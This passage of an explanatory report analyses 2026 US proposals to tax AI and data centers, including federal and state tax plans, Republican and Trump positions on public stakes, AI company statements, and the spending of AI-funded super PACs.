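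Warren and the critics also disagree about how much bills have risen. She wrote that electricity costs for families near large data centers had gone up by as much as 267% in five years. Scott Lincicome's *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is* (2026) cites a study finding that data centers slightly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, because a large, steady customer helps pay a grid's fixed costs. Both could be right, since Warren gives the worst local figure and the study a national average. But much of the construction boom came after 2023, so the study covers little of it. Lincicome, a vice president at the libertarian Cato Institute, concedes that demand is beginning to outrun supply and that some communities already see modest increases. He proposes making it easier to build power plants and transmission lines.

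The House referred Salinas's bill to three committees, and LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors.

### What bonus depreciation is worth

Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), would end bonus depreciation for new equipment in AI data centers without creating a new tax. Companies would have to deduct the equipment's cost over several years.

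If the 100-megawatt site has as many chips per megawatt as Larkspur, its chips cost about $1.6 billion. Deducting that amount at the 21% corporate tax rate saves a profitable owner $336 million in tax. Bonus depreciation changes when the owner gets those savings, but not the total. The right-hand column below uses the ordinary federal depreciation schedule for computers.

| Tax year | Tax saved with bonus depreciation | Tax saved without it |
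|---|---|---|
| 1 | $336 million | $67.2 million |
| 2 | $0 | $107.5 million |
| 3 | $0 | $64.5 million |
| 4 | $0 | $38.7 million |
| 5 | $0 | $38.7 million |
| 6 | $0 | $19.4 million |

Without bonus depreciation, the owner would pay about $269 million more in the first year and get it back over the next five. At 7% interest, waiting for that money would cost about $37 million. Salinas's tax would cost the same site nearly $44 million over five years, but in yearly installments, so the two burdens are similar.

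The calculation assumes that the owner makes enough profit to use the whole deduction at once. Microsoft does, but an AI developer that is losing money does not, so Warner's bill would cost it much less. The bill would mostly affect the profitable companies that build data centers.

The bill would also apply only if at least 20% of the site is used to develop or run AI. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%. For example, AI chips might fill a tenth of a building but use half its electricity. If the building counted as an AI data center, its owner would lose bonus depreciation on everything inside, including servers that handle email.

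An owner could keep the tax break by earning a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Many owners would presumably try, since $37 million is at stake on the chips alone. That would suit Warner's environmental aims but reduce the money for workers. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors letting businesses deduct investments immediately, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years if a tenth of the affected sites got a certificate. Their estimates range from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion.

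Warner would put this money in a National Workforce Transition Fund, which a separate bill would create. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026), the fund would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep or redeploy their staff. But Lautz and colleagues project that the revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to $0.6 billion in 2033, and that the proposal would lose money from 2034 on, as companies claim the deductions they had to postpone. The later losses depend partly on their assumption that the construction boom fades after 2030. If investment kept growing quickly, the postponed deductions on new equipment would outweigh the old ones coming due. Even so, a fund for displaced workers should not depend on companies continuing to build data centers.

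The disclosure rules in Warner's bill may do more for a site's neighbors than the tax change. Operators of data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more would have to report their monthly electricity and water use, their emissions and their backup generators. They could not use nondisclosure agreements to hide this information from the government. An operator that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day.

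### Wyden's tax on receipts

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. His August plan went further than Warner's but not as far as the nationwide ban on new data centers that Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted, according to E&E News' *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*.

In *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff proposed ending three tax breaks for new sites: bonus depreciation, a break for investing in low-income areas called opportunity zones, and a break for real estate investment trusts, which own property and mostly avoid corporate tax by paying out their profits. The staff argued that companies do not need this help, since the largest cloud companies were set to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026.

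The staff also proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators. It would exempt small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler and small in-house IT departments at companies that do not sell AI or cloud services. Equipment from before 2024 would reduce the tax for all but the largest companies. For example, a site with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe tax on four fifths of its receipts.

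A tax on receipts would miss a data center that a hyperscaler uses only for its own chatbot, because the site has no receipts. The staff would therefore estimate a minimum from the site's costs and tax either that or the actual receipts, whichever is larger. Suppose a hyperscaler owns the 100-megawatt site. A fifth of its chips' cost is $320 million a year, and electricity, wages and other expenses might add $100 million. With a 10% markup for profit, the minimum would be $462 million, and a 3% tax would be about $13.9 million. The staff left open the markup, the share of equipment costs and the exact rate.

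This rule addresses the same problem as Greg Casar's tax on tokens that a company uses itself. Companies already record their costs, so costs are easier to check than the market value of a token nobody sold. The rule would apply to operators with more than about $25 billion in data center assets. It would also apply to sites where one customer uses more than half the capacity, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services.

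Critics object most strongly to taxing receipts instead of profits. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on receipts could take 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin before the tax, and 200% of the profit of a company with a 2% margin.

*Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026) applies the tax to a model data center that cost $1 billion. The data center has $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit, a 15% margin. A 3% tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take 80% of profit, the new tax would take the rest. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24% to 44%.

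The Santa Clara figure is somewhat too high because the operator could normally deduct the new tax, saving about $1.4 million in federal income tax and bringing the total to roughly 96%. Michel also assumes that the operator could not raise its prices. It could probably pass part of the tax on to customers if all new American data centers owed it and computing were in short supply. That weakens both his warning that the tax could end construction and the staff's claim that the companies "most able to pay" would bear most of the cost.

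Michel is more persuasive about which companies the tax would hurt most. If hyperscalers have the highest profit margins, a tax on receipts would take a larger share of profit from their smaller rivals. The exemptions would help only some of these rivals; an independent operator that rents its site to a hyperscaler, for example, would still owe the tax.

### Canada and outer space

Lautz and colleagues also warn that both Warner's and Wyden's plans could push investment abroad, because neither covers foreign data centers. Wyden's staff anticipated this objection and suggested that America's lead in advanced data centers and non-tax barriers might keep companies from leaving, but said the issue needed more thought. They were more definite about data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to American customers. If a company claimed that its satellite was foreign, the government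 would collect the tax from those customers' payments.

Lincicome also warns about jobs and tax revenue going overseas, but he was writing about moratoriums. A ban forces a company to build elsewhere. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the 100-megawatt site about half a percent of the price of its chips each year, so few companies would move to avoid it. A higher tax on receipts, combined with the loss of several tax breaks, might persuade more of them to move.

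On October 23, eleven days before the election, Wyden released draft bills. The tax bill would also deny data centers the research and development credit, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). In its comments on the white paper, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the excise tax, had suggested looking at that credit. Wyden's announcement does not give the excise tax rate.

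A companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing a job to AI. If unemployment jumped, benefits could last 52 weeks, twice as long as usual, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Warren, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cosponsored the worker bill. The announcement lists no cosponsors for the tax bill, so Schumer's support for the benefits does not show that he supports the tax.

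### Illinois and the state tax breaks

States can change what data centers pay without an act of Congress. CBPP, a think tank that studies budgets and poverty, counts forty states that subsidize data centers, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. At a 6% sales tax, the exemption would save the owner of the 100-megawatt site $96 million on its chips. That is more than the combined value of federal bonus depreciation and five years of Salinas's tax. Ending the exemption would also be closer to a compute tax in the strict sense than any of the four federal plans, because it would tax the chips themselves.

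In February 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat running for a third term, called for suspending his state's incentives for new data centers for two years. Illinois had at least 222 data centers, the fifth most in the country, according to Axios' *Illinois freezes data center tax incentives amid energy concerns* (2026). Pritzker had signed the incentives into law in his first year in office. Between 2020 and 2024, they saved 27 data centers more than $983 million, or about $36 million each, as Dougherty reports in *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*.

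Pritzker also asked the legislature to raise data centers' electricity rates. When it did not act, in June he ordered the state's commerce department to stop signing new incentive agreements from July 1. "We can't let them cause our utility bills to go up," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). The order applied only to new agreements and did not raise electricity rates, but it gave the industry a reason to negotiate before the legislature's mid-November session, when he planned to bring up the issue again.

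Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, had ordered a similar pause. Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) counts 38 states that offer incentives. About two dozen of them were considering cutbacks. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Ohio, urged lawmakers there to keep data centers' sales tax exemption because manufacturers have a similar one. Lincicome would end all state and local subsidies, since he expects companies to build the data centers anyway. Wyden's staff make the same argument about federal tax breaks.

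In Virginia, the sales tax exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, and a dispute over it held up the state budget. The state Senate's finance committee proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. A site with 100 megawatts of backup generators would owe about $4 million a year, a little less than half what it would owe under Salinas's bill.

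## Where did Republicans stand on taxing AI?

Republicans were much more cautious than Democrats about taxing AI, and those who wanted to be tough on the industry mostly chose other means. President Trump talked about the public owning shares in AI companies. Candidates for Senate and governor promised to pause data center construction, and several senators wanted the centers to pay for their own power.

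News searches found no Republican nominee who endorsed a tax on AI, tokens or data centers. The searches were for Republican senators and these taxes, and for Vice President JD Vance and token taxes. They did not cover candidates' websites or campaign ads, so a less prominent nominee may have supported such a tax, and Republican ads may have attacked Democrats over one.

### Rounds and Hawley

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it taxed the technology. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He wanted decisions about AI to be made in America "rather than in China".

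Greg Casar, who wrote the House token tax bill, also expects a tax to slow AI adoption, but he welcomes the delay. The starting rates in his bill would probably cause only a short delay, so Rounds's warning applies better to a tax several times higher.

Rounds's point about China depends on what the government taxes. American companies are unlikely to move their data centers to China, since the United States restricts exports of advanced chips there. More plausibly, Chinese developers would catch up while American ones had less money to train new models. A token tax on sales to Americans would cost a Chinese seller as much as an American one, if the government could collect it. But an accounting firm might download a free Chinese model instead of buying tokens, and the tax would then help the competitor he had in mind.

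Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was more open to the idea. When Roll Call asked him about the push to tax AI companies, he called it "not bad". But his priority was guardrails that would give working people a say in how companies adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns, and protect them from higher electricity rates. He also thought Congress should consider "other ways" to make the companies work for the public good. Those could include a tax, but he did not say what it should apply to or how high it should be.

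Hawley's legislation took a different approach. In February, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source and disclose their electricity and water use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley was not up for reelection in 2026, so his remark is weak evidence of what Republican candidates thought they could safely campaign on.

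### Trump's offer to make the public a partner

On June 5, a reporter on Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. Trump described an arrangement in which "pieces could be given to the American public", according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (*President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). He said he had spoken with all the big companies and that they would come to the White House "probably next week". Four people told the Washington Examiner that his remarks surprised some of the leading companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

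Trump expected people to like AI better if they shared in its success. A few days later, he said "the public will become very rich" if AI companies gave something back (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*).

The likely sums are much smaller. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, the example given in Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), would be worth $60 billion. If the government sold the stake and divided the money equally, each American would get a single payment of about $175. If it kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, as Bernie Sanders's bill would allow, each person would get about $9 a year.

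Trump's model was Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a 10% stake in 2025. He said on June 5 that the country had made about $50 billion on the deal. By July 2 he put the gain at about $70 billion, and he told CNBC that "we really had no investment" (Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026)). But Intel received billions of dollars in federal funding in exchange for the shares, according to *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, a Reuters explainer reprinted by the Miami Herald. The gain is also unrealized until the government sells.

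### A gift of shares, a purchase and a tax

Trump did not settle whether AI companies would give the government shares for free or get something in return, and the two are very different. Suppose Larkspur, the invented data center company, is worth $10 billion and the government wants about 5% of it.

| | Larkspur gives new shares | Government buys new shares | 3% AI revenue tax |
|---|---|---|---|
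| Government receives | $500 million in shares | $500 million in shares | $30 million a year |
| Government pays | Nothing | $500 million | Nothing |
| Larkspur's cash | Unchanged | Rises by $500 million | Falls by $30 million a year, unless it raises prices |
| Who bears the cost | Existing shareholders | Taxpayers, if the shares lose value | Shareholders or customers |

A government purchase of a stake in Larkspur takes nothing from its owners, helps the company pay for more chips, and leaves the public with the risk. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism is fair for a purchase, but not for a gift, which brings the company no money.

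A gift of shares works much like Sanders's levy of half of each large company's shares, but is smaller and voluntary. Trump didn't find the resemblance odd, saying that he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic questions and that many of Sanders's supporters had voted for him.

Such a gift may not be entirely voluntary, because the president has a great deal of power over these companies. In June, his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and Semafor suggested that this kind of pressure could eventually lead to public ownership. What a company gives up in a negotiated stake could depend on how badly it needs the president's goodwill, whereas a tax passed by Congress would apply the same rule to every company.

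A stake also changes the government's incentives. Axios noted that the government would profit from helping the companies grow, which suits Trump's preference for light regulation. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warned in the Reuters explainer that the government would focus on its investment returns instead of protecting the public. A token tax creates a milder version of this problem because it raises more money when people use more AI. A shareholder, however, also gains when a company spends less on safety, at least until something goes wrong.

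Like Sanders's levy, neither kind of stake would slow automation directly, because AI would cost no more to use.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed government ownership from the right. He called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). In a post quoted by ArcaMax, he warned that nationalization would accelerate "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. Because he objects to government control, his argument applies to Trump's stakes if they come with votes or board seats, but hardly to a tax. Someone who shared his fear but wanted the public to benefit from AI would have reason to prefer the tax.

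### What came of the stakes

Trump's cabinet disagreed on what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Semafor reported that by mid-June the administration had not made a decision and the meeting with company heads had not taken place.

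Some Republican senators were doubtful too. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher". John Kennedy of Louisiana raised concerns at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, where he said of AI company leaders, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". His distrust could be a reason to tax the companies, regulate them or avoid going into business with them, so his position on a tax is unclear.

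On July 2, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) summarized a Financial Times story that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $50 billion at the $1 trillion valuation OpenAI hoped for. CNBC asked Trump about the offer the same day, and he answered by talking about Intel. A source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

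The idea was still under consideration that fall, but it was no more definite. In an interview published on October 1, TIME asked Trump why the government had not taken shares in the leading AI companies. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he replied (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He ruled out nationalizing them. About a month before the election, Republican candidates had no White House plan to offer voters as an alternative to a tax.

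### Trump and Vance on taxes

In his clearest statement about taxing data centers, Trump urged states to tax them less. "If I were governor, I would want data centers so badly," he said in August, adding that he would cut taxes to get them (Benzinga's *Trump Says Data Centers Could Be Bigger Than Oil* (2026)). He was criticizing Texas, where opposition to data centers had grown. His position was opposed to that of the governors of Illinois and Ohio, who had stopped granting new tax breaks, but his view of a federal token tax is unclear from these remarks.

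Trump also told TIME that data centers lower local taxes. He cited Loudoun County, Virginia, which he said made $1.5 billion from them. Much of Loudoun's data center revenue comes from a property tax on the computers inside the buildings, so it taxes AI hardware directly and still attracted an enormous number of data centers. His example weakens the claim that any tax will drive them away, but it doesn't show that a higher tax wouldn't, because Loudoun also has unusually good fiber-optic connections.

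Vance was suspicious of both AI regulation and the companies asking for it. When AI executives called for government oversight in September, he said their request felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He worried that heavy rules would help China and protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals. A news search found no statement from him for or against a token tax.

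Vance has also said that AI "will never replace human beings". If he is right, revenue from income and payroll taxes won't fall, and the main argument for a token tax fails. But he wants American workers to benefit from AI, an aim that could lead a politician to support sharing its profits even if few people lost their jobs.

### Pauses on construction

Republican candidates had to respond to voters' anger about data centers, regardless of the president's view of the facilities. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause". Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that candidates in both parties embraced the idea, including Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, who wanted a "conditional moratorium".

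Rogers's opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted public control of AI companies. Rogers did not propose a tax, but in his pledge he was tougher than most national Democrats on building more data centers.

Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire". Newsweek reports that he also criticized tax breaks for data centers. Of these Republicans' positions, his criticism of the tax breaks is the closest to the Democrats' tax plans, since ending a tax break would raise a data center's tax bill, as a new tax would. A Republican can present this as ending special treatment and avoid proposing a tax increase.

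A moratorium affects different companies than a tax does. A one-year moratorium would delay the 100-megawatt site from the earlier examples but cost Larkspur's existing data center nothing. Larkspur might profit, because its customers would have fewer alternatives and it could raise its prices. Both sites would pay Andrea Salinas's electricity tax, but they could operate. The moratorium would raise no money for displaced workers, and the town would lose a year of property tax on the new site.

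Rounds's objection applies more strongly to a national moratorium than to a modest tax, because a company can pay the tax and still build. A state moratorium does less damage to the national industry, since the company can build in another state. It also keeps data centers away from angry residents, which is what many of them want most.

### Making data centers pay for power

Other Republicans concentrated on electricity bills. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make technology companies pay for the power plants and other infrastructure their data centers need. Trump said he would sign it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and Husted blamed the Democrats. In September, Everett (2026, *Britt*) reported that Senator Katie Britt of Alabama wanted Congress to turn Trump's voluntary pledge on the same subject into law.

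This is a charge for a service, not an AI tax, although a company might not care much about the difference. If the 100-megawatt site needed $200 million of new power lines, a rule like Husted's would make its owner pay for them, instead of households paying through higher bills. That would help a family with its electricity bill more directly than Salinas's tax, but it would not help a bookkeeper who has lost her job.

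Republicans did not agree on how serious the electricity problem was. In August, Trump said data centers were "making their own power plants" and that communities refusing them were "making a mistake". Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) pointed out that some do, but others will draw power from the grid. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who was running for a fourth term, said the companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win local support. He directed state regulators to make data centers pay, presumably for the costs they add to the grid.

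The party's losses in November pushed Hawley further. The week after the election, he urged Senate Republicans to pass legislation before they lost their majority, and his plans included a national moratorium on data centers. Newsweek looked for possible allies and found senators in both parties who wanted stricter rules, but the strongest supporters of a national ban were Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Matt Hasan, an economist the magazine interviewed, thought Hawley had identified a real problem, but called a nationwide ban "a blunt and economically costly response". He preferred making developers pay for the extra power they need.

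## What did AI companies and their political groups say and spend?

Several technology executives spoke more favorably of an AI tax than Republican politicians did, though mostly in general terms or as something for a later date. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have endorsed any of the tax bills in Congress before the election. People and companies in the industry funded two rival networks of super PACs, which spent about $64 million on congressional races. The networks disagreed about safety rules, and published descriptions of their ads do not mention a tax on AI.

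| Date | Who | Open to | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | Large job losses |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Studying compute and token taxes | Moderate disruption |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Progressive tax, perhaps on AI profits | Extreme inequality |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Robot taxes, public wealth fund | None reported |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Levy on tokens, compute or revenue, as one option | Unemployment above historical peaks |
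| June 2026 | Sam Altman | Public stake in AI companies | None reported |
| August 2026 | Bill Gates | Tax on tokens and robots | None reported |
| By September 2026 | Gabriel Weinberg | 10% token tax | None reported |

### Amodei and Anthropic

When Amodei suggested the 3% tax in 2025, he told Axios that it was "not in my economic interest" but would be reasonable. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. To raise $1 trillion a year at 3%, AI companies would need annual sales of about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy.

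In October 2025, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which collects nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from outside researchers, including Korinek and Lockwood's work on token and compute taxes. The company wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its own revenue and profits. It added that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

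In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for a progressive tax, either a general one or one on the outsize profits he expected AI companies to make, according to Fortune (2026). Whether a tax falls on profits or revenue matters to Anthropic, which had told investors that it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. On that schedule, it would owe no profits tax for almost three years.

Amodei also gave billionaires a practical reason to support a good tax. Otherwise, he wrote in a passage that Roll Call quotes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". By the same logic, AI companies should help write a tax bill early.

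Anthropic published its own plan on June 10, 2026. The Associated Press covered it under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), which overstates the plan. Anthropic (2026) sorted its recommendations by how high unemployment might rise. At around 5%, it wanted the government to expand investment accounts, eventually to all working-age adults, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. At around 10%, it recommended expanding unemployment insurance and supported rules to slow how quickly firms replace workers.

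Anthropic listed a levy on tokens, compute or revenue only for a scenario in which unemployment rises above historical peaks, as one possible source of money alongside capital gains and consumption taxes. Even for that scenario, it said it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

Anthropic's framework recommends no AI tax at an unemployment rate of 4.0%, the level in November 2026, whereas Greg Casar's bill would tax the company even at that rate. In October 2025, Anthropic had listed token and compute taxes among measures for a moderate downturn, but its framework reserves such taxes for a more severe one. The highest monthly unemployment rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, and the rate reached about 25% in the Great Depression.

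In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published alongside the framework, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. If Congress began designing a token tax only after unemployment passed 15%, many people could be out of work for years before the tax raised any money.

Anthropic pledged $200 million to study economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship program, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A 3% tax on $11.7 billion in annual sales would raise about the same total, $350 million, every year.

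Amodei also wrote that AI companies should cover any increase in electricity rates that their data centers cause. He thought public hostility to data centers came largely from wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, a tax like Andrea Salinas's would not satisfy people for long, because it does nothing about jobs.

### OpenAI and a public stake

OpenAI put more emphasis on ownership. In a policy paper published on April 6, 2026, it suggested a public wealth fund and fast-response safety net programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It also called for robot taxes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). A robot tax usually falls on the employer that automates, so OpenAI's customers might owe it instead of OpenAI.

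Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the paper as a starting point, not a prescription. In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and build on its ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI was funding research but not backing a bill.

By then Altman had become less worried about jobs, saying in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely and that AI's impact had been smaller than expected, according to Roll Call. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described Amodei as "changing the narrative" on May 5, the day before the Journal's article on compute taxes. Amodei's warnings had helped make the case for a tax, and he was softening them as the idea reached a wider public.

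A milder forecast weakens the case for a token tax more than the case for a wealth fund, because the owners of AI companies could become extremely rich even if most people kept their jobs.

In June, Altman met Bernie Sanders and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, according to Osmonbekov. They may have meant stakes of very different sizes, since OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company and Sanders's bill would take half. A company that is losing money may find it easier to give up shares than pay cash.

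### Gates, Weinberg and the unanswered question

The clearest support for a token tax came from outside the leading AI developers. In late August, nine years after he proposed taxing robots, Gates called for a tax on robots and tokens. He argued that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use.

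Weinberg's rate is five times Casar's proposed starting rate of 2% of token value. But DuckDuckGo is mainly a search company, so a token tax would threaten its business much less than OpenAI's. Gates no longer runs Microsoft and was not committing the company to anything.

Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public stakes that members of Congress had proposed. Neither had answered by September 1, and neither appears to have taken a position on Casar's bill or Mark Kelly's before the election.

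Their silence does not prove that they opposed the bills, although Anthropic's framework suggests that it disagrees with Casar. Competition is a poor excuse for staying out of the debate. Anthropic wrote that any firm that slows down alone loses the market to its rivals, but a federal tax would also apply to Anthropic's large American rivals.

### Two networks of super PACs

The companies stayed vague about taxes, but their executives and investors spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, the larger of two rival super PAC networks, supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. The other network, Public First, supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values.

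| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million), its employees (over $3 million) |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million | At least $26.4 million |
| Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Aim | Federal AI rules that override stricter state laws | Federal AI rules that leave state laws alone until the federal ones are strong enough |

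Andreessen and Horowitz run a technology venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts spending by their network in 50 races. Half the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. Almost all the rest was spent opposing Bores.

The Public First total of $26.4 million is the sum of $18.5 million from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and $7.9 million from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), both as of December 1. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

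Both networks announced much larger sums. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed finds about $81 million in filings by Leading the Future's super PACs. The difference presumably includes money raised by the group's affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

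Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the other network, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given nothing beyond its original $20 million, so most of the money came from donors the public can't identify.

Other technology companies also had political groups. *Election 2026* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, counts 17 technology and AI committees that had together raised more than $237 million by June 12.

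Reports on the two networks' aims do not mention taxes. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, told Fox News that the network was backing candidates who understood the need for "a national regulatory framework on AI". A federal token tax would be compatible with such a framework. It would also reduce the value of AI companies that the network's donors own, so the donors would probably fight a tax that had a serious chance of passing.

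### The money for and against Bores

Leading the Future objected to Bores because of New York's RAISE Act. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines start at $1 million for a first violation, down from the $10 million Bores originally wanted, according to The New Republic.

Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with Bores, accused the network of warning Congress that anyone who regulated AI companies would face "complete political destruction". Leading the Future denied opposing regulation and blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war. But three months before Anthropic gave Public First $20 million, Leading the Future had announced that it would target Bores.

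Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him, nearly twice as much. Leading the Future put the total from groups it linked to Anthropic higher, at $21 million. Bores lost even though more was spent for him than against him, so these totals alone don't show that AI money caused his defeat. The attacks may still have hurt him, since a dollar of negative advertising can change more minds than a dollar of praise.

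A critic of Leading the Future noted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the group had not celebrated the result, and took this as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. He was guessing at the group's motives, and a group accused of buying elections has other reasons to keep quiet.

Leading the Future's choice of targets is better evidence of its motives. Its super PACs spent about $8.2 million opposing candidates in the whole election cycle, nearly all of it against Bores. They spent almost nothing against Mallory McMorrow, who would have been an obvious target if token taxes had provoked them. Tom Steyer ran for state office, so these figures would not include spending against him.

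Public First's money mostly helped supporters of a token tax. After Bores, the Democrat it helped most was Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who received $1.62 million in support and later introduced the token tax bill with Casar. Jobs and Democracy spent nine tenths of its candidate money on Bores and Foushee.

The group entered Bores's race to defend a champion of "AI guardrails", as its spokesperson put it, and it backed Foushee months before her bill existed, so its support doesn't mean that it was promoting the tax. But a network that Anthropic helped to fund evidently did not rule out a candidate over a token tax.

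### What the advertisements were about

Descriptions of the groups' ads suggest that the ads seldom discussed AI policy. Ads in Illinois praised Democratic candidates for past achievements such as voting for the Affordable Care Act, according to Political Bytes (2026), an automated news digest. In New York, Jobs and Democracy defended Bores against attacks on his former job at the data company Palantir. Particle News, another automated digest, reports that the groups' ads mostly left out AI and focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care.

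These digests are weak evidence. The one from Political Bytes was published in February, two months before Bores proposed his tax, so the ads it describes could not have mentioned his proposal. Nobody appears to have published a complete review of the later ads, so one about taxes may have been missed.

Ads on other subjects can still affect tax policy. An ad about immigration, for example, can help elect someone who votes against a token tax two years later. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Congress later passed a major cryptocurrency bill, according to a news story that Rep. Lieu's office reposted.

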